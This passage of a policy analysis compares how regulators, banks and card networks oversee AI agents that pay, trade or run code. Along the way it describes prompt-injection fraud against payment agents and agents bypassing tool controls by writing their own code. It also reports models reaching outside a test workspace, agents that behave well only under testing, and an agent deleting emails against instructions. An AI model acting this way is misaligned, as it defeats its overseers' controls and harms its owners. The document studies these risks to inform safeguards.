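The FCA's plans for AI agents are not yet law. In March it said it would consider whether payment rules needed to change for agents (Payment Expert, *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments*, 2026). By October it was planning a framework covering agents' identity, authority and accountability, and how they carry out transactions (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). At the end of November it described good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits (O’Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for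 agentic AI*, 2026). It also plans a policy workshop with firms and technology companies but hasn't set a date.

### Singapore checks each action

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has focused on the moment just before an agent acts. In July 2026 it published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework it wrote with eight companies including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. SAFR covers agents that can act on their own, for example by initiating payments or submitting trading orders, according to Fintech News Singapore.

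PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) describes how a bank's system checks an AI agent's actions before they happen. When the agent proposes an action, the system confirms what the agent is and what it may do, looks up the rules that apply to it, and checks the action against them. The system then allows the action, allows it but flags it for review, pauses it until a person approves, or refuses it. A log records every decision.

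If a company tells its agent to pay suppliers' invoices, the bank might allow a $3,000 payment to a regular supplier, flag a similar payment to a new one, hold an $80,000 invoice for the finance director and refuse any transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange. The bank needs sensible rules about amounts and recipients, but it doesn't have to predict what the model will do. Those rules can still fail. A thief who tricks the agent into paying a fake $3,000 invoice might get past them, and a busy finance director could approve held payments out of habit.

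Like the US Market Access Rule, SAFR checks each order rather than each program, but it isn't binding. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR isn't regulatory guidance and doesn't indicate what future guidance will require.

MAS has also issued broader guidelines that set out how it expects institutions to manage the risks of AI. They cover every financial institution and all types of AI, and MAS told parliament in August that this includes agents. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for AI in their services even if another company built or runs it. The guidelines take effect on October 7, 2027, and institutions have until October 2028 to meet some of them. MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management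 guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

Until then, MAS's advice to consumers is not to give agents the login details for their financial accounts. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said on November 19 that there weren't enough safeguards. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank. Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, reports that Chia said banks can't tell whether an agent has the customer's full authority or is keeping to its instructions.

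MAS therefore plans a common "know your agent" protocol. A bank would use it to learn the agent's identity, origin and reliability, whom it represents, and what the customer has authorised. The bank could then set its own terms and give the agent a separate channel. The agent's instructions would travel with its request, which would deal with part of the shirt problem. Somebody would still have to judge how reliable each agent is, and Goh doesn't say who.

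MAS is also setting up a sandbox for agents that use digital money. In one of its two trials, companies will let agents monitor their cash and move it between accounts, within limits the companies choose. Participating banks will set their own controls and decide which instructions to accept. A corporate treasurer can read a mandate more carefully than an ordinary shopper, so success in this trial would only partly support giving similar agents to the public.

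Outside finance, Singapore's general framework for agents offers organisations voluntary guidance. In May a member of parliament, Sylvia Lim, asked what would make the government turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors (MDDI, 2026). Voluntary guidance is easier to change than a law, which is useful while the technology is moving this quickly, but careful companies are the most likely to follow it.

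### The United States relies on existing rules

Robinhood was already a registered broker, so it didn't need a new kind of licence to offer trading agents. The Market Access Rule already required checks on the orders Robinhood sent to exchanges.

Robinhood itself designed most of the protections specific to agents, such as the dedicated account, the optional spending limit and the choice to approve each order. If a customer puts $500 in the account and the agent buys only shares, without borrowing, the customer can't lose more than $500. That cap would hold even if the customer approved orders without checking them or turned approvals off. It does little to reduce the risk that many agents sell the same share at once, since each could be trading within its own limit.

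Futures regulation is less settled. Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, said in March that the agency would not decide which products people may trade and would aim its enforcement at fraud and manipulation (Chmiel 2026, *CFTC Chief Just Said "We Do Not Decide What You Should Trade"*). That puts the CFTC closer to enforcement after the fact than to prior review. But Selig has also indicated that the agency may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice, according to Risk.net's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. The two positions are compatible if the new rules concern who is responsible for an agent rather than which agents are good enough to be allowed.

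The CFTC (2026) has started a series of public discussions on new financial technology. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) previewed an October 28 session about whether the agency's rules apply when an agent trades for someone, and what applying them would involve.

At the forum, Selig used the hypothetical example of a household appliance that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries to ask whether an agent's developer should have to register, who is responsible for what the agent does, and how a regulator could find the customer behind its trades (EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). He thought agents could give small traders better tools for managing risk, but warned that agents built on similar models might trade in similar ways. He promised a "grounded" approach to agents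 and asked the industry for its views (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*).

Someone paid to advise others on futures must generally register with the CFTC as a commodity trading advisor. Regulation 4.14(a)(9) exempts people who neither direct a client's account nor tailor their advice to that client's circumstances, which covers publishers of newsletters and standard trading software. An agent that knows a customer's positions and places the orders looks much more like an adviser than a newsletter. But several companies may have built the agent, and the customer may have written the strategy, so it isn't obvious which of them is the adviser. The FCA faces a related problem, because general information is harder to tell from advice when a language model uses personal details.

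If the CFTC required developers to register, it would at least know whom to contact when an agent caused trouble. This would make later enforcement easier without slowing each release, but registration would be a much weaker check than the CFTC's old review of futures contracts.

### The European Union asks what a system is for

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the act defines as the use the provider intends for it, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, but not making payments or trading shares.

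The act's list of high-risk uses works fairly well for software that does one job. It is harder to apply to a general agent, whose provider may describe it as an assistant for office work and let customers connect almost any tool. If a customer adds a tool that can trade shares, the agent could lose the customer's savings, but its risk category doesn't change because trading isn't on the list. If a bank uses the same agent, with no new tools, to decide who gets a loan, the agent becomes a high-risk system.

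The act does cover systems whose purpose changes after release. Under Article 25, a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. In the loan example, the bank would have to assess the system's compliance, even though the developer knows more about how the model behaves. For most uses on the list, including credit scoring, providers assess their own compliance, so even high-risk systems usually go through something closer to self-certification than to prior approval.

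The act's rules take effect in stages. Bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The act as passed set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its rules on listed high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The date doesn't affect agents that only pay or trade, because those uses aren't listed. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the act had created uncertainty about how the EU would treat agents in finance, and that British banks were ahead of European rivals in testing agents with customers, partly because of the FCA's approach.

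EU financial law covers some of the gap. A company that initiates payments from customers' bank accounts needs authorisation from a national regulator, much as in the UK. Banks must also generally verify the customer with two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone, and link the approval of an online payment to a specific amount and recipient. This rule would stop an agent from changing a €30 purchase into a €3,000 one after the customer approved it, but it also makes a shopping agent less useful because the customer has to be there. Small payments and payments to trusted recipients can be exempt, but banks that exempt small payments must limit either their number or their total value before checking the customer again. Without a combined limit, an agent could do a fair amount of damage through many small payments to different shops.

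### Payment networks decide which agents to admit

Card networks can apply a similar review without a law. In April 2025 Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce, two programmes that let agents pay by card. Mastercard registers and verifies an agent before it can use Agent Pay. The customer's bank and the network then replace the card number with a token, which the network can tie to that agent and to limits the customer has agreed to. Leaking the token does less harm than leaking the card number, because a thief can't use the token freely elsewhere.

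Shops also need to tell a customer's agent from the many bots that copy their prices or test stolen cards. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, uses digital signatures to do this. An approved agent signs its request to a shop's website with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against a public key. A program impersonating the agent can't produce the signature.

A signature identifies the agent making a request but doesn't show that the agent has understood its customer. A registered agent could still accept the first offer it receives, as those in Magentic Marketplace did, or buy a $29 shirt that the customer only wanted to look at. Card networks would learn more by comparing disputes across agents, because an agent whose customers complain ten times as often as others' probably has a fault. The networks are well placed to do this because complaints about all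 the agents on their cards eventually reach them or the banks that use them.

A card network can also cancel an agent's tokens the same day without proving anything in court, whereas the FCA's enforcement cases often take years. Honest developers have reason to worry about this power, because two companies could decide which agents may pay by card across much of the world. Both companies earn money from card use, so they have a motive to admit agents that spend a lot. But fraud and disputes cost their member banks money, which gives the companies some reason to be careful.

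Registration also covers only payments that go through the programme. An agent can instead use a bank transfer, a cryptocurrency wallet or a card number already saved at a shop. The shirt agent needed only an old approval from the shop.

### Staged review of AI prescriptions in Utah

Medicine offers an example of review that loosens as evidence comes in. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them. After that, they check a weekly sample.

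The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. This limit probably protects patients more than the reviews do, because it stops the system from prescribing a dangerous drug even if it reasons badly. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, so letting an AI write first prescriptions for acne went a step further.

The stages can catch common mistakes. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and physicians always noticed, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one error in the first 100 patients and an over 99% chance in the first 500. If a mistake happened once in 10,000 patients, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding it in the first 500. The weekly samples would have to catch these rarer mistakes, along with any new faults that appeared after a change of model.

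A payment company could copy the stages by having staff approve an agent's first 100 payments, check the next 400 afterwards and then check only a sample. The second stage would be riskier than in Utah, because the company may be unable to recover a payment to a thief, while a patient can stop using a cream after a physician spots a mistake. The company could reduce that risk by delaying payments to new recipients for a day. This approach suits trading poorly, because a person who reviews one agent's orders won't see what thousands of other agents are about to do.

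### Who pays when an agent overspends

If an agent spends $3,000 of a customer's money on something the customer told it not to buy, who bears the loss in the United States depends partly on how the agent paid. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but that limit doesn't apply if the user had the cardholder's authority or reasonably appeared to have it. Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and other electronic transfers, is less protective in this situation. Under its official commentary, a customer who gives someone else access, such as a relative or co-worker, is fully liable for transfers that go beyond what the customer allowed. This liability lasts until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

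The rule predates AI agents, and it isn't clear whether software, or the company that runs it, counts as such a person. If either does, customers could bear most of the losses from their agents' mistakes, which would give developers little reason to prevent them. A customer could try to recover the money from the developer, but few people would sue over a small purchase.

A customer can't easily get out of a purchase made by an agent. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract doesn't lose its legal force merely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. Most of the argument would be about whether the action is attributable to the customer.

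UK banks must generally refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, but a customer who once agreed to let an agent pay may have authorised a payment they didn't want. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse many customers who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000. That scheme was written for cases where the customer was deceived. If a thief uses a prompt injection to deceive the agent without its owner's knowledge, it is unclear which set of rules applies, or whether either does.

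Courts have dealt with trading programs simpler than AI agents. In April 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine made it close some customers' positions automatically, which forced them to buy the cryptocurrency ether from a trader, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake that B2C2 should not have been allowed to exploit, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Because the programs did exactly what they were coded to do, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and expected when he wrote its program. That test would be difficult to apply to an agent built on a language model, since nobody wrote the rule that produced a particular trade.

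Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, including who caused the loss.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't negligent. But it covers only injuries, damaged property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover an unwanted purchase, which is a purely financial loss, and it wouldn't cover the business data that PocketOS lost.

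Public authorities can also sue under general consumer law after a product's release. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states.

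These suits show how later enforcement works when a company needed no approval to launch, though they aren't about payments or trading. The states could sue under existing law, but they had to wait for evidence of harm and sued nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. If the states win, OpenAI can pay far more than most publishers of agent tools could. Waiting for evidence is easier to defend for small payments than for the harms alleged here, because money can compensate a customer for a bad trade much better than it can compensate a family for a death.

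The table runs roughly from checks before release to enforcement afterwards.

| Regime | Gate | Reviewer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah prescription pilot | State approval, then a physician's approval for the first 100 patients | The state and physicians | The state can end the pilot |
| UK financial services | Licence for the firm if the agent's activities need one | FCA | Prosecution, fines or restrictions on the firm |
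| EU payment services | Licence for the firm, and customer checks on most electronic payments | National regulators and banks | Fines or loss of the licence |
| Visa and Mastercard programmes | Registration of the agent | The card network | Loss of access to the programme |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Assessment before release, usually by the provider | Mostly the provider | Fines or withdrawal from the market |
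| Singapore's SAFR | Check before each action, not binding | The bank or other institution | None under SAFR itself |
| US share trading through a broker | Registration of the broker and automatic checks on orders | The broker, under SEC and FINRA supervision | Fines or suspension of the broker |
| US futures trading by agents | Registration for some advisers, with no special gate for agents | CFTC for registration | Action against fraud, manipulation or failure to register |
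| US state consumer law | None before release | Courts, after a suit | Penalties, compensation or a court order |

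## How far contract listing fits payments, code execution and market access

For each new contract, a US futures exchange writes down the terms, explains why they comply with the rules and publicly vouches for them. Few regulators ask providers of AI agents to do the same. Whether regulators should ask this depends on how closely an agent's power resembles a contract. The power to make payments is fairly similar to a contract, but the power to execute code has little in common with one. Market access also fits well, though mostly because brokers already do much of what a listing would require.

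### Four features of a listed contract

Reviewers of futures contracts can rely on four features: the terms stay fixed once people hold positions, the contract trades on one exchange, a published price or official result determines who owes what, and somebody has the power to stop trading.

| Feature | Payments | Code execution | Market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Mostly, since each payment has an amount and a payee | No, since every program is new | For each order, but not for the strategy |
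| One venue | No, but a few networks and banks handle most payments | No | A few exchanges, which most investors reach through a broker |
| Known settlement source | For what the agent paid, but not for what the customer wanted | Rarely | For prices, but not for who caused a crash |
| Power to suspend | Yes, at the bank or network | Only where someone else hosts the agent or the systems it uses | Yes, at the broker or exchange |

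Software can check a payment's amount and payee before the money moves, but an agent's means of payment can change. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) deals with agents that obtain new accounts, credentials or entitlements while they work. Suppose an agent with a $200 card limit opens an account with a stationery supplier, which offers it $5,000 of credit. The description of its ordering tool hasn't changed, but the agent can now commit its owner to 25 times as much. The paper proposes requiring a separate authorisation before any new resource becomes active.

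The missing settlement source is a bigger problem. Both sides of a wheat future can look up its final price, but there is no published record of what a customer meant. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to get an urgent document to an office by the next morning, and the agent spends $150 on a courier. The user never set a price, so it is debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority. A reviewer can limit the cost of such disputes in advance but can't settle them.

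Payments are easier to suspend than futures contracts. A bank can block a card within seconds, whereas the CFTC can halt a certified contract only in narrow circumstances. Gardhouse and colleagues note that EU authorities can sometimes ask online services to cut off the interface through which people reach an AI system. Cutting off the interface would stop an agent running on a company's servers, but not one running on its owner's laptop.

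### A listing file for a payment tool

Suppose a firm wants to release a tool that lets an agent buy office supplies for small businesses. Its listing file might look like this:

| Item | What the provider would file | Financial counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Buying office supplies that the customer has requested | Description of the goods and the market for them |
| Who may delegate | An owner or finance officer with a verified identity; the agent can't pass its authority to another agent | Rule that only authorised people may send orders through a broker |
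| Limits | $200 per payment and $600 per day for each customer | Position limits and credit limits |
| Permitted payees | Suppliers on the customer's list; a new one needs the customer's consent and a 24-hour wait | Approved warehouses and grades for delivery |
| Manipulation tests | 3,000 attempts to trick the agent, with a pass mark set beforehand | Evidence that traders can't easily manipulate the contract |
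| Reversal of errors | Card payments only, and a refund from the provider for anything outside the limits | Margin and the clearing house, which cover a trader's default |
| Records | The customer's request, the proposed payment, the limits in force and the outcome | Trading data that identify each trader |
| Triggers for suspension | Any payment above a limit, or disputes over more than 1% of a week's payments | Power to halt trading or switch off an algorithm |

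Spending limits let a reviewer calculate the worst-case loss without predicting what the model will do. If a fault made every agent spend its full daily allowance before anyone noticed, 10,000 customers would lose $6 million. A provider with $1 million could refund only about 1,600 of them. The reviewer could cap the first release at that many customers or demand a larger deposit, as the exchanges did with margin on bitcoin futures.

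The manipulation tests give weaker assurance. If none of 3,000 independent attempts succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in 1,000. But real attackers learn from their failures, so the limits have to keep losses tolerable even when an attack works.

Reversal has the loosest counterpart in contract listing. A clearing house doesn't undo a trade because somebody regrets it, and a futures trade stands even if the exchange's certification was false. But card customers can dispute a charge and get the money back (a chargeback). People who pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency often can't, which is why this file allows only cards.

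Much of the file describes protections that already exist. Desai and Riedl imagine a historian who asks an agent to acquire works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have pushed one rare book up to $24 million, as happened to a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. When the agent tries to buy it, the card company declines the purchase because the price exceeds the historian's credit limit. For smaller sums, a customer can ask the bank for an alert whenever a payment exceeds, say, $250.

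A credit limit is a poor substitute for a spending limit because it reflects what a customer can repay rather than what they meant to spend. The file's $200 limit would prevent many losses that a $10,000 credit limit would allow.

Neither would prevent small mistakes. Desai and Riedl cite a *Washington Post* reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without asking. The card company notified the reporter, who could have cancelled or disputed the charge. Correcting such a purchase takes less work than making a reviewer anticipate it, so a sensible file would focus on large losses and irreversible payments.

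### The same file for code execution

Some of the items used for payments also work for code execution. A provider of a code tool can verify who delegates authority, keep a log of commands and replace the list of payees with a list of permitted network addresses. The purpose and the limits are much harder to write. An accurate statement of purpose would be "whatever the customer's task requires". A limit on running time or memory caps the computing bill, but it wouldn't stop a command to delete a database, which needs very little of either.

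*Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Amazon, Anthropic and Google have agents call tools through structured forms, and how the company's software can enforce the format of those forms. A payment form has fields for the amount and the payee, and software can check both against set limits. In a form for running code, the important field contains a whole program, and checking the field's format doesn't establish what the program will do.

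An agent can also create a tool that nobody listed. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, consider an agent that has to send email through a tool its company controls. If the agent can run code, it can write its own function that sends email directly, without any of the controls on the tool the reviewer approved. Kaptein and colleagues note that most agents in large companies didn't yet have unrestricted code execution as of March 2026, but coding agents need much of that freedom to be useful.

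Even an agent that builds nothing new can combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence. Reading a customer database and emailing a supplier are both routine, but an agent that does the first and then the second may have leaked the database. A reviewer who examines 20 tools separately makes 20 checks, but those tools allow 400 sequences of two steps and 8,000 of three.

Asking a person to approve the email only partly solves this. An attacker can lead the agent to that point through a series of innocent-looking steps, and the person may see only the last one.

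Kaptein and colleagues propose that software outside the agent assess each step in light of the agent's earlier steps. A policy in their framework takes four inputs (the agent's identity, its steps so far, the step it proposes and the state of the organisation) and returns the probability that the proposed step would break a rule. Sending an external email might score close to zero on its own but 0.9 after the agent has read restricted records. An ordinary list of permitted tools is a special case of such a policy that ignores the earlier steps.

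This approach addresses the right problem, but the paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with a vendor, Kyvvu. Someone also has to foresee which sequences are dangerous before writing the policies. The reviewer had the same difficulty, although a company can add a policy after an accident without withdrawing the tool.

Listing the place where the code runs is more promising. The file would set out which data and passwords the workspace contains and which network addresses it can reach. If the workspace holds only a copy of the data and has no outside connection, any tools the agent writes can act only on that copy. A reviewer could also refuse to allow restricted records and outgoing email in the same workspace. Banks similarly separate staff who advise on confidential deals from staff who trade.

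However, the workspace has to contain the agent. In tests with a deliberately weak workspace, Anthropic's newest models still used files or passwords from outside it in about 3% of scenarios. Isolation also makes an agent less useful, because somebody eventually has to move its work into a live system. That step is narrow enough that a reviewer can set terms for it, such as a recent backup, a delay on deletions and a person's approval.

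### The same file for market access

When an agent trades shares through a broker, the broker already verifies the customer, sets credit limits, blocks orders that look like mistakes, keeps records and can close the account. A separate filing with a tool registry would mostly repeat this work, and the registry would have less information than the broker about the customer and the orders.

For a payment tool, the manipulation tests measure whether an outsider can trick the agent. A trading agent needs those tests as well as others that measure whether its own orders could distort a price. Reversal also helps much less in trading, because a refund would compensate the agent's owner but not the other investors who bought or sold at the distorted price.

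For market access, the file also needs to cover the risk that many agents trade the same way at once, which matters less for payments. Suppose 200,000 customers each let an agent manage $500, and the agents all react to the same news by selling the same share. Together they send $100 million of sell orders, though each order is within its limit. A position limit wouldn't help because it restricts each trader separately.

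The provider or broker could therefore estimate the largest combined order that agents with the same model and similar instructions might send, and state how it would slow those agents down. But a broker sees only its own customers' orders. An exchange could add up orders from all brokers if each order carried a tag identifying the model, much as algorithmic orders in India carry a tag identifying the algorithm.

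Agents within one firm can cause a similar problem. Kaptein and colleagues describe an advisory agent that reads about a confidential deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's reply may bring deal-related information back to the advisory agent, which also holds restricted data. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so reviewing either one's file wouldn't reveal the breach. The firm would have to review both agents' activity together.

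### Whether to certify the agent, the transaction or the tool

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue for certifying the agent itself. They want developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders, unlike "AI henchmen", their term for agents that serve their users regardless of the law. For some high-stakes roles, an agent would need a minimum score on a test of obedience to the law before anyone could deploy it.

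O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that punishment afterwards is enough in these roles. Violations may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, and companies may be unable to pay damages. They favour certification most strongly for government agents, because legal immunities make lawsuits a weak threat to governments. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* adds that fear of prison or disgrace may restrain an official but not an agent that merely does what its user wants.

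They say they are unsure whether to require approval for private companies. Approval could protect the public, but if governments designed it badly, it could also restrict innovation and personal liberty. They suggest lighter duties, such as publishing which laws an agent is instructed to follow and how reliably it follows them.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) goes further, calling for compulsory tests of high-risk agents before deployment and industry-specific limits on how independently they may act. *Certified Safe* (2024) had already urged governments to consider requiring approval for the most advanced models, though it recommended that they lay the groundwork first.

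A serious objection to certifying an agent's behaviour is that the agent might behave well only during the test. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this "performative compliance" and recommends better tests and monitoring after release. A $200 payment limit avoids this problem because it works whether or not the agent is sincere.

Limits are little use when the danger comes from a power the agent needs to do its job. An agent that decides disability benefit claims must be able to refuse some of them, and a spending cap cannot stop it from refusing the wrong ones. Behavioural tests are worth having for such an agent, despite their flaws. For an agent that buys printer paper, limits prevent most of the harm and cost less than tests.

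Desai and Riedl think that existing institutions can handle most of the commercial risk. A wildly mistaken purchase hurts the customer, the seller, the bank and the AI company, so they all have reason to prevent it. If one company's agents cause too many returns and chargebacks, sellers can refuse to deal with them. Desai and Riedl also propose that agents explain any irreversible step before taking it, so that the customer can correct a misunderstanding.

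In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe a broader version of this view, which the libertarian writer Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation". Under it, the government would enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise leave developers alone.

This argument is persuasive for ordinary shopping, where the people who bear the losses can refuse the transaction. It is much less persuasive for trading, because an investor hurt by a crash never had the chance to turn the agents away. Even in shopping, sellers can refuse an agent only if they recognise it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity for allegedly disguising its shopping agent as a human customer. Amazon needed a preliminary injunction to enforce its refusal, and a small shop could hardly do the same.

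Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to pay more attention to the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what an agent does, because adding one can raise the risk without adding to anyone's duties under the EU's AI Act. Makers of agents' tools mostly fall outside the act's main categories because they provide neither the model nor the whole system. California and New York instead place duties on large developers, but those laws wouldn't cover a lone programmer who publishes a payment tool.

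Events in the United States in 2026 show that acting on a whole model can be a blunt measure. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed on June 2, set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Center for American Progress, which considers the result a licensing system in effect. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that the administration also revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable over security fears.

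The withdrawal of Fable cut off people who used it to draft letters as well as anyone who might have used it to attack computers. Withdrawing one tool would have been narrower, but it might not have worked, because an agent that is good at hacking can hack through almost any tool that runs code. The case for regulating tools instead of models is therefore strongest for payments, where a few banks and networks control what a payment tool can do.

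### Delay, capture and changing models

Companies object to prior review partly because it makes them wait. The June order lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, secured this shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

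A listing file needn't take that long. A futures exchange can file a new contract one business day and start trading it the next, and a provider could do the same for a payment tool with low limits. The regulator would then sometimes find a fault after customers had started using the tool. That is probably tolerable with a cap of $600 a day, but requiring approval first would be safer for a tool that pays suppliers $50,000 at a time.

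The process could also benefit incumbents. If each filing cost $50,000, a company with a million customers would pay five cents per customer, while a company with 1,000 customers would pay $50. A regulator that lacks experts may also let the largest companies write its standards. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 and paid senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000 a year. METR, which tests AI models, offered between $200,000 and $340,000 for technical roles.

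A simple file reduces both problems, because a bank examiner can check a $200 limit without knowing how a language model works. Standard forms would help small firms further, although the CFTC has warned exchanges about certifications copied from a template.

Another objection is that approval becomes meaningless when the model changes. Hernandez Delgado proposes treating agents somewhat like Spanish investment funds, which can't operate until the national securities regulator has authorised them. Major retraining or a jump in capability could trigger a new review. Some developers release new models every few months, so a strict version of this rule could keep an agent under review almost permanently.

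In the payment file, only the manipulation tests depend much on the model. The other seven items would stay the same if the provider switched models. The provider could rerun the tests, file the results and continue operating unless the results were worse. It would need a new review only to raise the limits, admit new kinds of payee or let someone else delegate authority.

This shortcut works less well for code execution and market access. A new model might be better at escaping from its workspace, or more likely to sell at the same moment as its copies. Providers would have to repeat the tests for both risks before moving customers to the new model.

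### Unlisted agents and foreign developers

Anyone can avoid a listing rule by building an agent at home. OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers, had about two million weekly users by February 2026, according to Desai and Riedl. It can execute any command the user could type. A security researcher at Meta had to step in after it deleted her emails against her instructions.

Listing can still affect such an agent when it needs someone else's cooperation. The agent can't charge a card unless the bank approves the payment, or buy shares unless a broker accepts the order. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the same idea to government services, which would admit only registered agents. Each copy an agent makes of itself would need its own entry in the register.

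These gates fail if the agent logs in with its owner's password and so looks like the owner. Code that runs on a private computer may not pass through a gate. O'Keefe and colleagues mention chips that would not run an agent without a certificate, much as an iPhone restricts which apps its owner can install. They suggest that the government could run its own agents only on such chips. Extending the requirement to everyone would cover more of the agents that bypass the gates, but it would give the certifier power over what people run on their own machines.

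Legal action over home-built agents that damage other people's systems mostly has to come after the damage. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers.

Strict rules may also drive developers abroad or push customers towards foreign products. War on the Rocks argues that every unpredictable pause in access to American models encourages companies and governments to adopt Chinese ones, which are cheaper and nearly as good.

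Foreign competition is a serious threat to rules on models and code execution, since a customer can download a foreign model and run it anywhere. The threat is weaker for payments and trading, because a developer in Shanghai or Dublin whose agent charges American cards still depends on American banks, and one whose agent trades on the New York Stock Exchange still needs a broker with access to it. US futures exchanges gave a similar warning about foreign competition in 1999, with little evidence.

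War on the Rocks objects more to the unpredictability of the American pauses than to review itself, and wants the kind of formal body that the June order avoided creating. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on October 13 that the government still hadn't published its framework and that which models it covered was unclear. A developer can't design a product to meet criteria it hasn't seen, whereas a futures exchange can read the CFTC's criteria before it drafts a contract.
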